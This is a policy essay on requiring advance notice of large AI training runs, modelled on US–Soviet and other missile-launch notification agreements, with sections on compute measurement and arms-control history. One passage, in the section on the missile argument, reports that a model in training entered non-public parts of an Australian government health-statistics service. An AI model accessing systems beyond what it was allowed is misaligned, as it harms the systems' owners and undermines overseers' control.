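# Advance notification of large AI training runs, modelled on missile-launch notification

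## Training runs, compute reports and the question of timing

Advance notification of AI training runs is a proposed rule that would require anyone planning a very large run to tell an international body before it starts. The idea comes from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other of certain missile launches, and the Hague Code of Conduct later spread a similar practice to many more states. A rule for AI could instead require reports once a run has passed a certain size, or after it has finished. Data centres already keep much of the information that these later reports would need.

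### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. A training run is the whole computation from the first step to the final saved model, even if it is interrupted, for example by a machine failure, and resumed from a saved copy.

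The largest runs need specialised chips joined by very fast connections. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described hundreds or thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The numbers have since grown. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. In July 2024, xAI brought together 100,000 H100s at a single site.

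*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Most engineers call the training stage pre-training. In this stage the model learns from a vast amount of text, images or other data, which has traditionally used most of the computing. Enhancement corresponds to post-training, in which the developer shapes and extends what the model can do, for example by reinforcement learning, where the model tries things and receives a score. In deployment, people use the finished model.

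These stages are becoming harder to separate. Erben and colleagues point to developers who keep updating a model instead of training a new one, and to others who spend heavily on post-training an existing model. Both practices make an advance-notice rule harder to apply, because the rule needs a start date and continuous updating may not have one.

### How to measure a run, and how long it lasts

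The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) it performs. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine.) Engineers can estimate training compute before the run begins. For most current models, it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters in use × the number of tokens, the word fragments from which the model learns. The factor is 6 because passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

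A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a run or model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators use compute mainly because they can learn it early, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after training or even after release, as Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. But compute is a rough guide to danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it for now but warns that it will probably not be enough in future.

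People also disagree about what belongs in the total. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the AI Act, tells developers to count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples written by another model) unless those data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, but compute used to test the model does not. Erben and colleagues regard generating synthetic data as closer to compiling a dataset than to training, and would keep it separate. A run near the threshold could therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the definition. An early estimate is even less reliable if it has to include samples that the developer has yet to generate and discard.

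The length of a run follows from its size and the speed of the machines:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Total FLOP is the size of the whole run. The number of chips includes only those working on this run, which may be fewer than the building holds. FLOP per second per chip is the peak speed in the maker's data sheet, and it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers typically double the speed. (Analysts often use this chip as a unit, so a stock with the capacity of 1,000 H100s is 1,000 H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains.) The last term, which engineers call utilisation, is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier steps to finish. The answer is in seconds.

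A developer can therefore shorten a run without changing the model. Doubling the number of chips halves the time if utilisation stays the same. Replacing total FLOP with a threshold in the same formula gives the time at which the run will cross that threshold. At a steady speed, a run that uses ten times the threshold crosses it a tenth of the way through.

### What the developer knows

The developer is the company or body that designs the run and owns the resulting model. It becomes more certain about the run in steps, which Erben and colleagues set out roughly as follows.

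| Time | What the developer knows |
|---|---|
| 3–12 months before the start | Design ideas, an approximate parameter count, the most compute it could obtain |
| 1–3 months before | The model's architecture, the amount of data, a preliminary training plan |
| 2–6 weeks before | Results of small trial runs, which make the compute estimate more reliable |
| Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration, with chips committed to it |
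| The start | First measurements of actual chip use |
| The end, typically 2–6 months later | The compute actually used |

This timetable is partly guesswork. AI companies publish little about how they plan, so Erben and colleagues relied on limited data, informal talks with employees, and the economic argument that nobody commits so much money without planning. That argument is good support for the order of the steps but weaker support for the number of weeks, which will differ between companies and may shrink when a developer builds on an existing model instead of designing a new architecture.

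### What the compute provider knows

A compute provider owns or operates the data centre where the run takes place. It is often a cloud company renting machines to the developer, but it can also be the developer itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts firms such as Meta that mainly use their own machines as compute providers, so that nobody can escape a rule by calling the work internal.

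Cloud customers can reserve machines for days or months, or rent them on demand and pay by the hour or even the second. Before the work begins, the provider knows who the customer is, or at least claims to be, and how many chips of which type they want. During the work, it can monitor power use and the traffic between machines, and some providers also record how heavily each chip is used. When the work ends, it knows how many hours to bill. It does not normally see the customer's code or data, because cloud companies design their services to keep those private.

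The provider knows the number of chips and their peak speed, and it can measure or assume a utilisation. Multiplying these by the length of the booking gives what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, an upper limit on the size of any run the customer could carry out there. The provider can calculate this limit before a run starts, but it cannot tell from the booking how the customer will use the compute. The customer could use the same chips to train one very large model, to train several smaller ones, or to answer users' questions for the whole period.

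Once the work is under way, patterns of activity can help identify a training run. Large-scale pre-training tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the outside. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would be as accurate in commercial data centres, because researchers had mostly produced the test workloads themselves on a few types of machine. They also note that even a 5% error rate could be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no one had systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. Identifying a training run would also not reveal its purpose. Shavit notes that training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and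 only the code and data differ.

A compute provider can reliably report how much computing a developer uses, but it knows little about the plan behind that use. Early notice therefore has to come from the developer, either directly or through a declaration that the provider requires. If the developer and the provider are the same company, there is no separate provider to report on the developer's computing use.

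### From customer records to an international agency

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim proposed similar rules for compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). A provider would identify the organisation behind a very large order, check its details against government registries, watch for use that exceeds the stated project's needs, and report high-risk cases to the government. Sastry and colleagues discuss a broader duty for both cloud companies and developers to report the compute used in large training runs.

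However, each provider's records cover only its own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies this as the main weakness of relying on them, because they leave out computers that a developer runs on its own premises and do not add up one customer's use across providers. A developer could split a run between two companies and stay below the threshold at both. If the two companies are in different countries, neither government sees the whole run in its own reports.

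Some proposals therefore include a receiving agency, an international body that would collect and combine reports from several countries. They differ in who reports to it and what happens next. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that either governments or an international regulator could require large providers to keep customer records and report suspicious activity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which the developer notifies its own government or an international body before training, and the provider checks that notice before releasing the machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a much stricter draft treaty that would ban the largest runs. Its central body would receive declarations of permitted runs and share information about them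 with the parties.

Belfield imagines a slower route. Government AI safety institutes would begin by telling one another such things as when a company plans to start training, and states would pool summary figures on data centres and large cloud jobs. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could grow out of this. He thinks it more likely to consist of American allies than to include China, given US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger at chip export controls and Western fear of espionage. Such an agency could still add up the parts of a split training run among its members, but it would do little for two rivals who each want to know what the other is about to do, the situation the 1988 agreement addressed.

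### Four moments for a report

Advance notice of a training run could reach the agency at the planning stage, months ahead, or shortly before the run starts. At the planning stage the developer has a budget and a rough design but may still change almost everything, and a provider may not yet have an order to report. Shortly before the start, the configuration is final and the chips are committed, so the estimate is far better, and a provider may have a booking to check it against.

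The alternative to advance notice is a report made after a run has begun. The report could be required when the run crosses a compute threshold, which means somebody has to keep a running count. A provider can do that for its own machines, but only the developer can do it reliably for a run spread over several sites. The largest runs would be reported earliest in their course because they cross the threshold soonest. The report could also be required after the run ends, when the developer has its final figures and the provider has its bill. By then the model exists, and anyone who has obtained its weights can copy them without being detected.

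The earlier a developer must report a training run, the more time other governments have to ask about it, prepare tests of the model, or object before the developer has spent the money. Early notice might also spare them an alarming surprise. But an earlier report relies on less certain estimates, and some of the runs it describes will change or never take place. It may also reveal to competitors and rival states what a company intends to do as well as what it has done. The agency must also rely more on the developer's own account, because the power readings, chip records and bills that could confirm the report do not yet exist.

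## What the missile-launch agreements require and how they have worked

The United States and Russia watch for missile launches with satellites and ground radars, which can track a rocket from launch to impact. But operators may find it hard to tell a missile test or a satellite launch from the start of an attack (Maitre, 2023, *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction*). They have little time to decide, because a ballistic missile can carry a nuclear warhead thousands of kilometres within minutes. Advance notification of a launch lets them know what to expect. It is a confidence-building measure, which helps rivals avoid misreading each other but does not limit what they may launch.

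### From the 1971 rule to the 1988 agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union began with the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, in which each promised to warn the other of a planned missile launch only if the missile would leave its own territory and fly in the other's direction. A year later, the Incidents at Sea agreement added warnings to ships and aircraft about dangerous activity on the high seas. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notification, gives the lead time for these warnings as three to five days. The warnings mark out an area to avoid but need not reveal that the hazard is a missile.

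SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty that the United States never ratified, would have gone a little further. Alberque and colleagues describe it as covering missiles launched from submarines as well as from land. But according to the U.S. Department of State's commentary on the 1988 *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, SALT II had no notification rule for submarine-launched missiles, and it left out single test flights that stayed within a country's own territory.

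President Reagan proposed in 1982 that the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of every long-range missile launch. Soviet negotiators at first refused to discuss such measures separately from a full arms treaty. Relations improved after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and in 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where experts and translators exchange official messages.

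By May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union had put very similar wording on launch notices into the draft of START, the arms-reduction treaty they were still negotiating. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), American officials proposed in mid-May to take this part out of START and agree on it at once, and the two foreign ministers signed it on 31 May. This meant they did not have to wait for START, which took until 1991.

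### What the six articles require

The treaty is about a page long. Article I of the *Agreement* (1988), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, covers any launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). The missile's direction and distance no longer matter, so even a test that begins and ends inside Russia needs a notice. The launching country must send the notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, the launch area and the impact area.

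Under Article II, a notice stays valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. The sender does not have to report a cancellation, or a delay that keeps the launch within those four days. The treaty does not specify what happens after that, but a later launch would presumably need another notice at least 24 hours ahead.

This rule saves the sender from issuing repeated corrections, but the recipient may wait four days without knowing whether a launch is delayed or cancelled. This uncertainty matters very little to an early-warning officer, because nobody can mistake a launch that never happens for an attack.

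Article III sets how detailed a notice must be. For a launch from land, the notice must name the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a sea, a bay or one quarter of an ocean, so the submarine's position stays secret. The notice must also give geographic coordinates for the impact area, either for its corners or for the centre of a circle with a stated radius. The sender decides how large this area is. A large area still shows that the missile is not heading for a city, but reveals little about how accurately it is supposed to land.

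The last three articles are brief:

- Article IV provides for consultations when both sides want them.
- Article V leaves their other agreements untouched.
- Article VI brings the treaty into force on signature, sets no end date and lets either side leave with 12 months' written notice.

The treaty does not require a notice to state the type of missile, the number of warheads, or the purpose or hour of the launch. It requires no report afterwards, provides for no inspections and sets no penalties. The country receiving the notice has no right to object or ask for a delay.

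Secondary accounts sometimes overstate the scope of the 1988 agreement. A summary table in Alberque and colleagues lists space launchers under it, but the text covers only ICBMs and SLBMs. START later extended the duty to notify to ICBMs and SLBMs used to carry objects into the upper atmosphere or space. It also required each side to name the missile type and give technical details of its telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground in flight. Those additions lapsed in December 2009, but the 1988 agreement remained in force because it was a separate treaty.

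### How well the 1988 agreement has held

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption to the launch notices since 1988. The notices outlasted the Soviet Union and then most of the arms control built around them. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, in February 2023, but its foreign ministry said launch notices would continue. The State Department still listed the 1988 agreement as in force in April 2025. Russia even notified the United States before attacking Ukraine with an Oreshnik missile in 2024.

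New START expired in February 2026. Alberque and colleagues infer compliance since then from the fact that neither government has accused the other of a breach. The lack of accusations is meaningful evidence because each side has sensors that would detect an unannounced launch and would have good reason to complain about one. But outsiders cannot check, because both governments keep the notices and most compliance information confidential.

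For the same reason, there appears to be no public count of the launches notified under this agreement or any of the later ones. No one outside the two governments can show how often a notice prevented a false alarm. The agreement has lasted a long time, which shows that both sides think it worth keeping but doesn't prove that it has made war less likely.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

According to Maitre, Russian radar operators reportedly detected a rocket heading towards Moscow on 25 January 1995 and identified it as an American submarine-launched missile. Russian forces went on alert automatically, and officers readied the briefcase from which President Yeltsin could order a nuclear strike. They soon realised that the object was a Norwegian research rocket.

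Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry of the launch, but the ministry failed to pass the notice on to the people who needed it. A longer lead time or more detail in the notice would not have helped. The 1988 agreement did not apply, since Norway was not a party to it and the rocket was not a weapon.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers reduce this danger for American and Russian launches because their staff's job is to handle such messages. Maitre recommends that other states set up equivalents that can pass on information at any hour. Even then, someone has to get the message from the receiving office to the officers watching the radar. A system for reporting launches therefore has to include this last step inside the receiving government, which a treaty between governments can easily leave out.

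### The American–Russian data centre that never opened

The Norwegian incident added to worries about the state of Russia's forces after the Soviet collapse, and the two governments sought a more ambitious arrangement. In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share information from their early-warning systems. A memorandum of June 2000 provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where Americans and Russians would work together around the clock. Alberque and colleagues put the planned staff at 16 Americans and 19 Russians, with 62 more Russians in support.

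The centre would have grown in three phases. In the first, each side would have reported its own ICBM and SLBM launches, using data from its warning sensors. The second would have added shorter-range missiles that flew more than 1,500 kilometres or rose above 500 kilometres, and the third would have lowered the distance threshold to 500 kilometres. The two sides would also have exchanged information about other countries' launches. For each missile, they would have given the general class, the compass direction, and the times and areas of launch and impact.

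A second memorandum, from December 2000, provided for a pre- and post-launch notification system to go with the centre. It kept the 1988 agreement's 24-hour minimum and four-day window. It added space launches, reports within 48 hours after a launch, and a way to extend the window with one hour's notice. Maitre writes that the two countries extended their bilateral agreement in 2000, but they never put the new system into practice.

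Talks on carrying out the plans stalled in 2001, when George W. Bush succeeded Clinton. Disputes over funding, legal liability and tax held up the centre, but missile defence was a deeper problem. Russia had promoted openness about launches partly to weaken American interest in missile defences, and the new administration wanted those defences more than it wanted the centre. Russia then refused to start the notification system while the United States went ahead with missile defence in Europe. The Obama administration reopened the talks but made little progress, and the two governments gave up after the United States concluded that Russia had broken a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

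Much of what the notification system required was not new. The added difficulty came from setting up a permanent joint office, with staff, buildings and budgets to argue over, and from sharing data from each side's warning sensors, both of which gave the two governments more reason to delay. The 1988 agreement required only a short message sent through existing offices.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

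While those talks were failing, a much larger group of states adopted the Hague Code of Conduct in November 2002. It grew out of an export-control club of countries that make advanced missiles, and its main purpose is to slow the spread of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. Launch notification is one part of it. Membership has grown from 93 states at the start to 145, with Qatar the latest to join, in March 2024. (Alberque and colleagues give 154 in one passage and 145 in another; 145 matches the other recent sources.)

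*The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), reprinted under its original name by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is voluntary, and its commitments are political, not legal. Subscribing states resolve to exchange notices before launches and test flights of ballistic missiles and space launchers. A notice "should include such information as" the general class of the vehicle, the planned launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Unlike the 1988 agreement, the Code does not call for an impact area.

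Subscribing states also declare their missile and space-launch policies every year, along with the number and class of vehicles they launched in the previous year. They share these declarations only with one another. The Code lets states take commercial confidentiality into account in what they declare about space launchers.

States post their notices on a shared online platform that Austria runs, so one message reaches every subscriber. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, in *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), notes that the Code sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define which missiles and launchers it covers. It only encourages states to send notices as early as possible. Maitre found that some subscribers do not report missiles with a range below 500 kilometres, and practice also differs on research rockets of the kind that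 caused the alarm in 1995. SIPRI adds that the Code has no way to verify what states declare. Subscribers take all decisions by consensus, so a single state at the meeting can block a stricter rule, and none of the many proposals to widen the notification rules has succeeded.

The number of subscribers is also a poor measure of coverage. SIPRI counted at least 27 states with ballistic missiles in 2022, so most subscribers probably have no missile tests to report. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria have not subscribed.

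The largest known breakdown involved the United States and Russia, two of the Code's most important members. The United States held back its notices under the Code because it wanted the bilateral system of 2000 to come first. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but suspended them in 2008, citing American non-compliance among other complaints. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*, American officials reportedly told the Code's secretariat in May 2010 that they would give notice of most of their missile and satellite launches. The American notices began in June, and the United States hoped that Russia would resume its own.

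The later record is less clear. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium writes that both countries have fulfilled their obligations under the Code alongside the 1988 agreement. Alberque and colleagues think nobody can judge this from open sources. They call overall compliance with the Code "spotty" and do not regard it as a reliable global tool. An earlier Consortium brief (2022) was more positive, describing notices for long-range tests and space launches as general practice. Both views could be partly right, since members could report most of their long-range launches but report shorter ones only when they choose. But the EU has long promoted the Code, and the Consortium gives no figures that outsiders could use to check its favourable view.

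### India–Pakistan and Russia–China

Two other pairs of nuclear-armed neighbours have their own agreements. India and Pakistan signed theirs in October 2005, seven years after both tested nuclear weapons, and Russia and China signed theirs in October 2009. Alberque and colleagues describe the terms as follows.

| | India–Pakistan | Russia–China |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles tested from land or sea, but not from submerged submarines; no cruise missiles | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km, if fired in directions that broadly face the other country; all space launches |
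| Lead time | At least 72 hours before a five-day launch window | Between 24 hours and 30 days; the notice stays valid for 14 days |
| Content | The launch window, with separate warnings to aircraft and ships | Type of vehicle, launch area, date and time; impact area for missiles, compass direction for space launches; a further report within 48 hours after the launch |

The India–Pakistan agreement also restricts the tests themselves. A missile may not cross the border or the Line of Control, the military boundary in Kashmir. It may not fly within 40 kilometres of either line or land within 75. These limits make a test look less like an attack even if the notice does not arrive, which could well happen because notices pass through foreign ministries and embassies.

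Indian and Pakistani officials told Alberque and colleagues that the other side had not given notice of some launches when it should have. The agreement also allows several launches in one window, which could add to fears that a test is cover for a surprise attack. It does not cover cruise missiles, such as the BrahMos that India accidentally fired more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan in March 2022. No rule about planned tests could have produced advance notice of an accident, but India also did not use its hotlines to Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later.

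Russia wanted an agreement with China because most Chinese ICBM tests fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory. China accepted one that allowed exceptions. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), a specialist website, reports that each country could withhold notices "in exceptional cases" during the first five years, and for up to two missile launches a year after that. Alberque and colleagues give a stricter limit for the early period, one launch in five years, but agree on the later figure. The exemption lets each side keep its most sensitive tests secret without breaking the agreement, so an unannounced launch is not clear evidence of bad faith.

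Russia and China have extended the agreement to December 2030, as TASS reported in *Russia's lower house extends ballistic missile launch notification deal with China*. Its focus on direction is less useful than it once was, because in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partly in orbit and could reach Russia even if fired in the opposite direction.

### China's tests of 2024 and 2026

China has no such agreement with the United States, and Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons. China does not normally test eastwards, and its officials fear that American intelligence would learn from advance notice when and where to look. China's missile forces also depend on mobility and concealment, so regular notices could reveal patterns in their testing. Chinese officials have sometimes argued that notification should be part of wider arms control that addresses the larger American and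 Russian arsenals.

China nevertheless gave notice when it fired an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometres over the Pacific on 25 September 2024. It was China's first such test there since 1980. Recipients reportedly included the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it. In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues saw the episode as a hopeful sign that China might accept a formal arrangement.

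Two months later, on 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. It landed about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited by the EU Consortium. China again notified several countries, which a defence ministry spokesman cited as proof of openness (Global Times, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026). But a US official said the notice came only a few hours ahead, gave too little detail and fell well short of what the other four recognised nuclear powers do (AsiaOne, *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*, 2026).

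At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 11 August, the American delegate said that China had not warned every country the test might affect, and that those it did warn had received "only two hours' notice at best", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). The same day, the United States and 40 other governments issued a joint statement calling on every country that launches ICBMs, SLBMs or space launchers to give at least 24 hours' notice, including the class of vehicle and the launch window, area and direction. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) lists the signatories, all of which subscribe to the Hague Code.

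China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the criticism. China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026) quotes him as saying that China does not belong to the Hague Code and is not bound by it. He called the notice a gesture of goodwill and accused the United States of neglecting its own notification duties. He said that China had carried out only three ICBM tests, the fewest of the five recognised nuclear powers.

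Li is right about the law. China had no duty under the Code, and the Code sets no written deadline that even a subscriber giving two hours' notice could have missed. The 24 hours in the joint statement match the 1988 agreement, which China is not a party to either. But the reply does not show that a day's notice would be hard to give, and China has accepted a 24-hour minimum for launches covered by its agreement with Russia.

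The claim of three tests seems to cover only launches into the Pacific, in 1980, 2024 and 2026. It is hard to reconcile with the regular northward tests that led Russia to seek an agreement. The United States sent no notices under the Code for years, but Li's reported remarks include no example of a recent launch that it failed to notify.

Chinese officials did not give their own figure for how far in advance they sent the July notice. A few hours may be enough to stop an early-warning officer from mistaking a test for an attack, if the message reaches them, but it leaves much less time to ask questions, warn smaller neighbours or move ships. The governments were therefore arguing partly about the purpose of a notice, and they had no agreed minimum to settle the dispute.

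### Narrow and broad schemes

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last when they address a real security concern, while broad and intrusive schemes often fail. They also find that agreements between two states last longer than those among many. The 1988 agreement and the abandoned data centre fit this pattern well. So does an airspace-monitoring system that NATO and Russia declared ready for initial use in 2011 and abandoned in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

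Some ways of broadening a notification scheme seem riskier than others. Requiring more information does not appear to make an agreement fail. The Russia–China agreement goes further than the 1988 one by covering space launches and requiring the time of launch and a report afterwards, and both sides have still renewed it. Nor does a narrow scope guarantee compliance. The India–Pakistan agreement covers a short list of missiles, and each country accuses the other of breaking it. The schemes that collapsed depended on joint operations and shared sensor data, which made them vulnerable to disputes between the governments.

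The Hague Code attracted a broad membership of 145 states with terms loose enough for each to interpret in its own way, and its consensus rule makes those terms hard to tighten. It still lacks several of the countries whose launches cause most concern. A small group that starts with a fixed deadline and a clear list of covered launches avoids the problem of loose terms, but it leaves countries outside the group uninformed.

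There are only a handful of cases, and governments choose which agreements to sign. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared a false alarm and already had the wording they needed. Their agreement may have lasted as much because of that shared fear as because of its modest design, so copying the design might not be enough for rivals who do not share a similar fear about AI training.

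## Deciding what advance notice is for

American and Soviet negotiators wanted launch notices mainly so that neither side would mistake a test for an attack. Supporters of advance notice for AI training also want time to prepare for a new model, a record to hold the developer to, or a chance to stop a dangerous run. How early the notice has to arrive depends on which of these benefits the rule's designers want.

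### Four purposes and the timing each needs

A notice can prevent a misreading only if the people who will interpret an event receive the notice before they see the event. A few hours' notice can be enough, provided the message does not stop at a ministry, as Norway's did in 1995.

Governments and testers (the organisations that probe a model for dangerous abilities) need much longer to prepare. But the end of training matters most to them, because only then can they test the finished model. Suppose a run lasts 120 days at a steady speed. A notice sent 30 days before the start gives testers 150 days to prepare, and a report on the first day gives them 120. If the report is due when the run crosses a compute threshold, the time left depends on how far the run's total compute exceeds that threshold. A run that uses ten times the threshold leaves them 108 days, while a run only 10% above it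 leaves them 11. Notice before the start therefore helps testers most when runs are short, since a first-day report on a long run gives them nearly as much time.

A notice can also create a record to compare with later evidence. The developer writes down how much compute it expects to use and what it expects the model to be able to do, and inspectors later check this against bills, power readings and test results. The developer has to file the notice before the results come in so that it can't adjust its predictions to fit them. Filing an hour before the run starts is early enough, and it makes the record more accurate than filing earlier would, because developers settle the final configuration only in the last days or weeks. A list of notified runs also helps inspectors recognise a large run that was not notified.

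Notice meant to give someone the chance to stop a run needs the longest lead time, because the recipient has to read it, ask questions, reach a decision and enforce it, ideally before the developer has spent much money. The recipient also needs legal power, since under a rule that only requires notice, the developer can carry on despite an objection. An approval rule provides that power by barring a run from starting until the recipient consents or a waiting period ends. An authority could also step in after the start, since developers can pause a run and resume it from a saved copy. By then, however, someone could steal the partly trained model, and the developer would have a large investment to defend.

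### The missile argument, premise by premise

The argument for launch notices has three premises:

1. A rival that sees a launch may mistake it for an attack.
2. The rival has only minutes to correct the mistake.
3. A notice corrects it cheaply.

The first premise mostly fails for training. A training run is a computation inside a building that does not strike anyone, and a rival cannot readily see it begin. Large data centres are becoming harder to hide. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that a site drawing a gigawatt of power would make economic sense only for training the most advanced models, and that satellite images can show its gas turbines or its connection to a power plant. But the same chips could also run models for users, so a building's size is weak evidence that it is used for training. Even a rival that guesses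 correctly will not know which day a run starts, so the start will not cause alarm that a notice could prevent.

One important exception is that a model in training can do something that looks like an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a rival country's model got into a military network in the same way, the network's defenders might well suspect that country's government. But a notice giving the run's start date and size would not help them much, because they would need to know that the intrusion was an accident, and nobody could have written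 that in a notice weeks earlier.

The second premise applies to incidents of this kind but not to training itself. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Either government might then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A training run lasts weeks or months, so a government that hears of one on its tenth day can still ask about it through an embassy. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in the same article, says that Chinese officials may need days or longer to agree on a response before anyone talks to the Americans. That delay could be disastrous in a missile crisis but would matter little during a four-month training run.

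As for the third premise, training notices would be more burdensome than launch notices and correct fewer misunderstandings. The 1988 agreement requires only a date, a launch area and an impact area. From the expected dates and compute of a training run, competitors could estimate when a model will come out, how good it will be and what it cost. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry messages about what governments themselves do, while private companies carry out the most advanced AI research. A government would first have to obtain the plans from its companies, and Al-Sayed describes American regulation as too light to ensure that the government could get them.

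A launch notice also works because the rival's fear is mistaken. The missile is only a test, and the rival's own radar soon confirms that it is heading where the notice said. A training notice might confirm a well-founded fear. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and lists military uses of AI from intelligence analysis to choosing targets. A government that shares this view will not be reassured to learn that its rival is about to start training a stronger model, and it has no equivalent of radar to check the notice.

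Training notices could still correct a mistake that develops more slowly. A government that knows little about a rival's AI work may overestimate it and speed up its own work in response. Several years of honest notices might show that the rival trains fewer or smaller models than the government feared. But reports of completed runs, similar to the annual declarations of past launches under the Hague Code, could do this just as well.

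So the purpose for which governments designed launch notices carries over least. Record-keeping carries over better, because inspectors could compare training runs with notices as radar operators do with launches, provided they can detect the runs. Arguments for the other two purposes, preparing to test a new model and stopping a run, have to come from the regulation of AI companies. Launch notices give ships and aircraft time to keep clear, which is a much smaller task than preparing to test a model, and the 1988 agreement gives the recipient no right to stop a launch.

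### Belfield's case for sharing before training

Belfield starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models at every stage, including before and during training where appropriate. They also agreed to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. Belfield asks what they should share before training begins, and his list includes dates, compute and security measures.

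His first argument is that advance notice would make governments aware of a powerful new model in time to prepare for it. They used to learn of such a model from the company's blog post, which left them to catch up in a hurry and made an ill-judged crackdown more likely. With notice, they could ready their police and cyber defences for its misuse. Schools, universities and job centres could plan for its effects. Testers could reserve staff for the weeks after training ends, which might shorten the testing.

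Early information could also help officials assess risk. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance tends to vary with the compute and data used to train it, so a company's declared compute, run length, dataset size and expected abilities should be roughly consistent. Officials would have good reason to question a company that declared an enormous run but expected only modest abilities. The contents of the dataset matter too, because one full of biological sequences could give the model abilities useful for both medicine and weapons. Security agencies could help protect the data and machines from spies and saboteurs if they knew where the run would take place.

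Finally, Belfield argues that advance notice would make companies more accountable. A company would state in advance which teams and outside organisations will test the model, and how much time and support they will have. After release, anyone could check whether it kept its word. Governments would also gain some assurance that nobody is conducting secret or badly protected runs on their territory. Belfield thinks the extra work would be small, because a company about to spend so much on a run already has this information and has made most of the plans.

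His paper is a short discussion piece and does not measure whether early information has improved any test or prevented any harm. Much of the benefit he promises would also come from a report made on the first day of training, or even later. Schools and testers need to know when a model will become available and have little use for its training start date.

Three of the benefits do depend on getting information before the run starts. Security agencies need it to protect the machines from the first day. Officials who are worried about the training data can ask the company to remove some of it before training, which is much easier than removing what a model has already learned. And a prediction is more credible if the company makes it before seeing any results.

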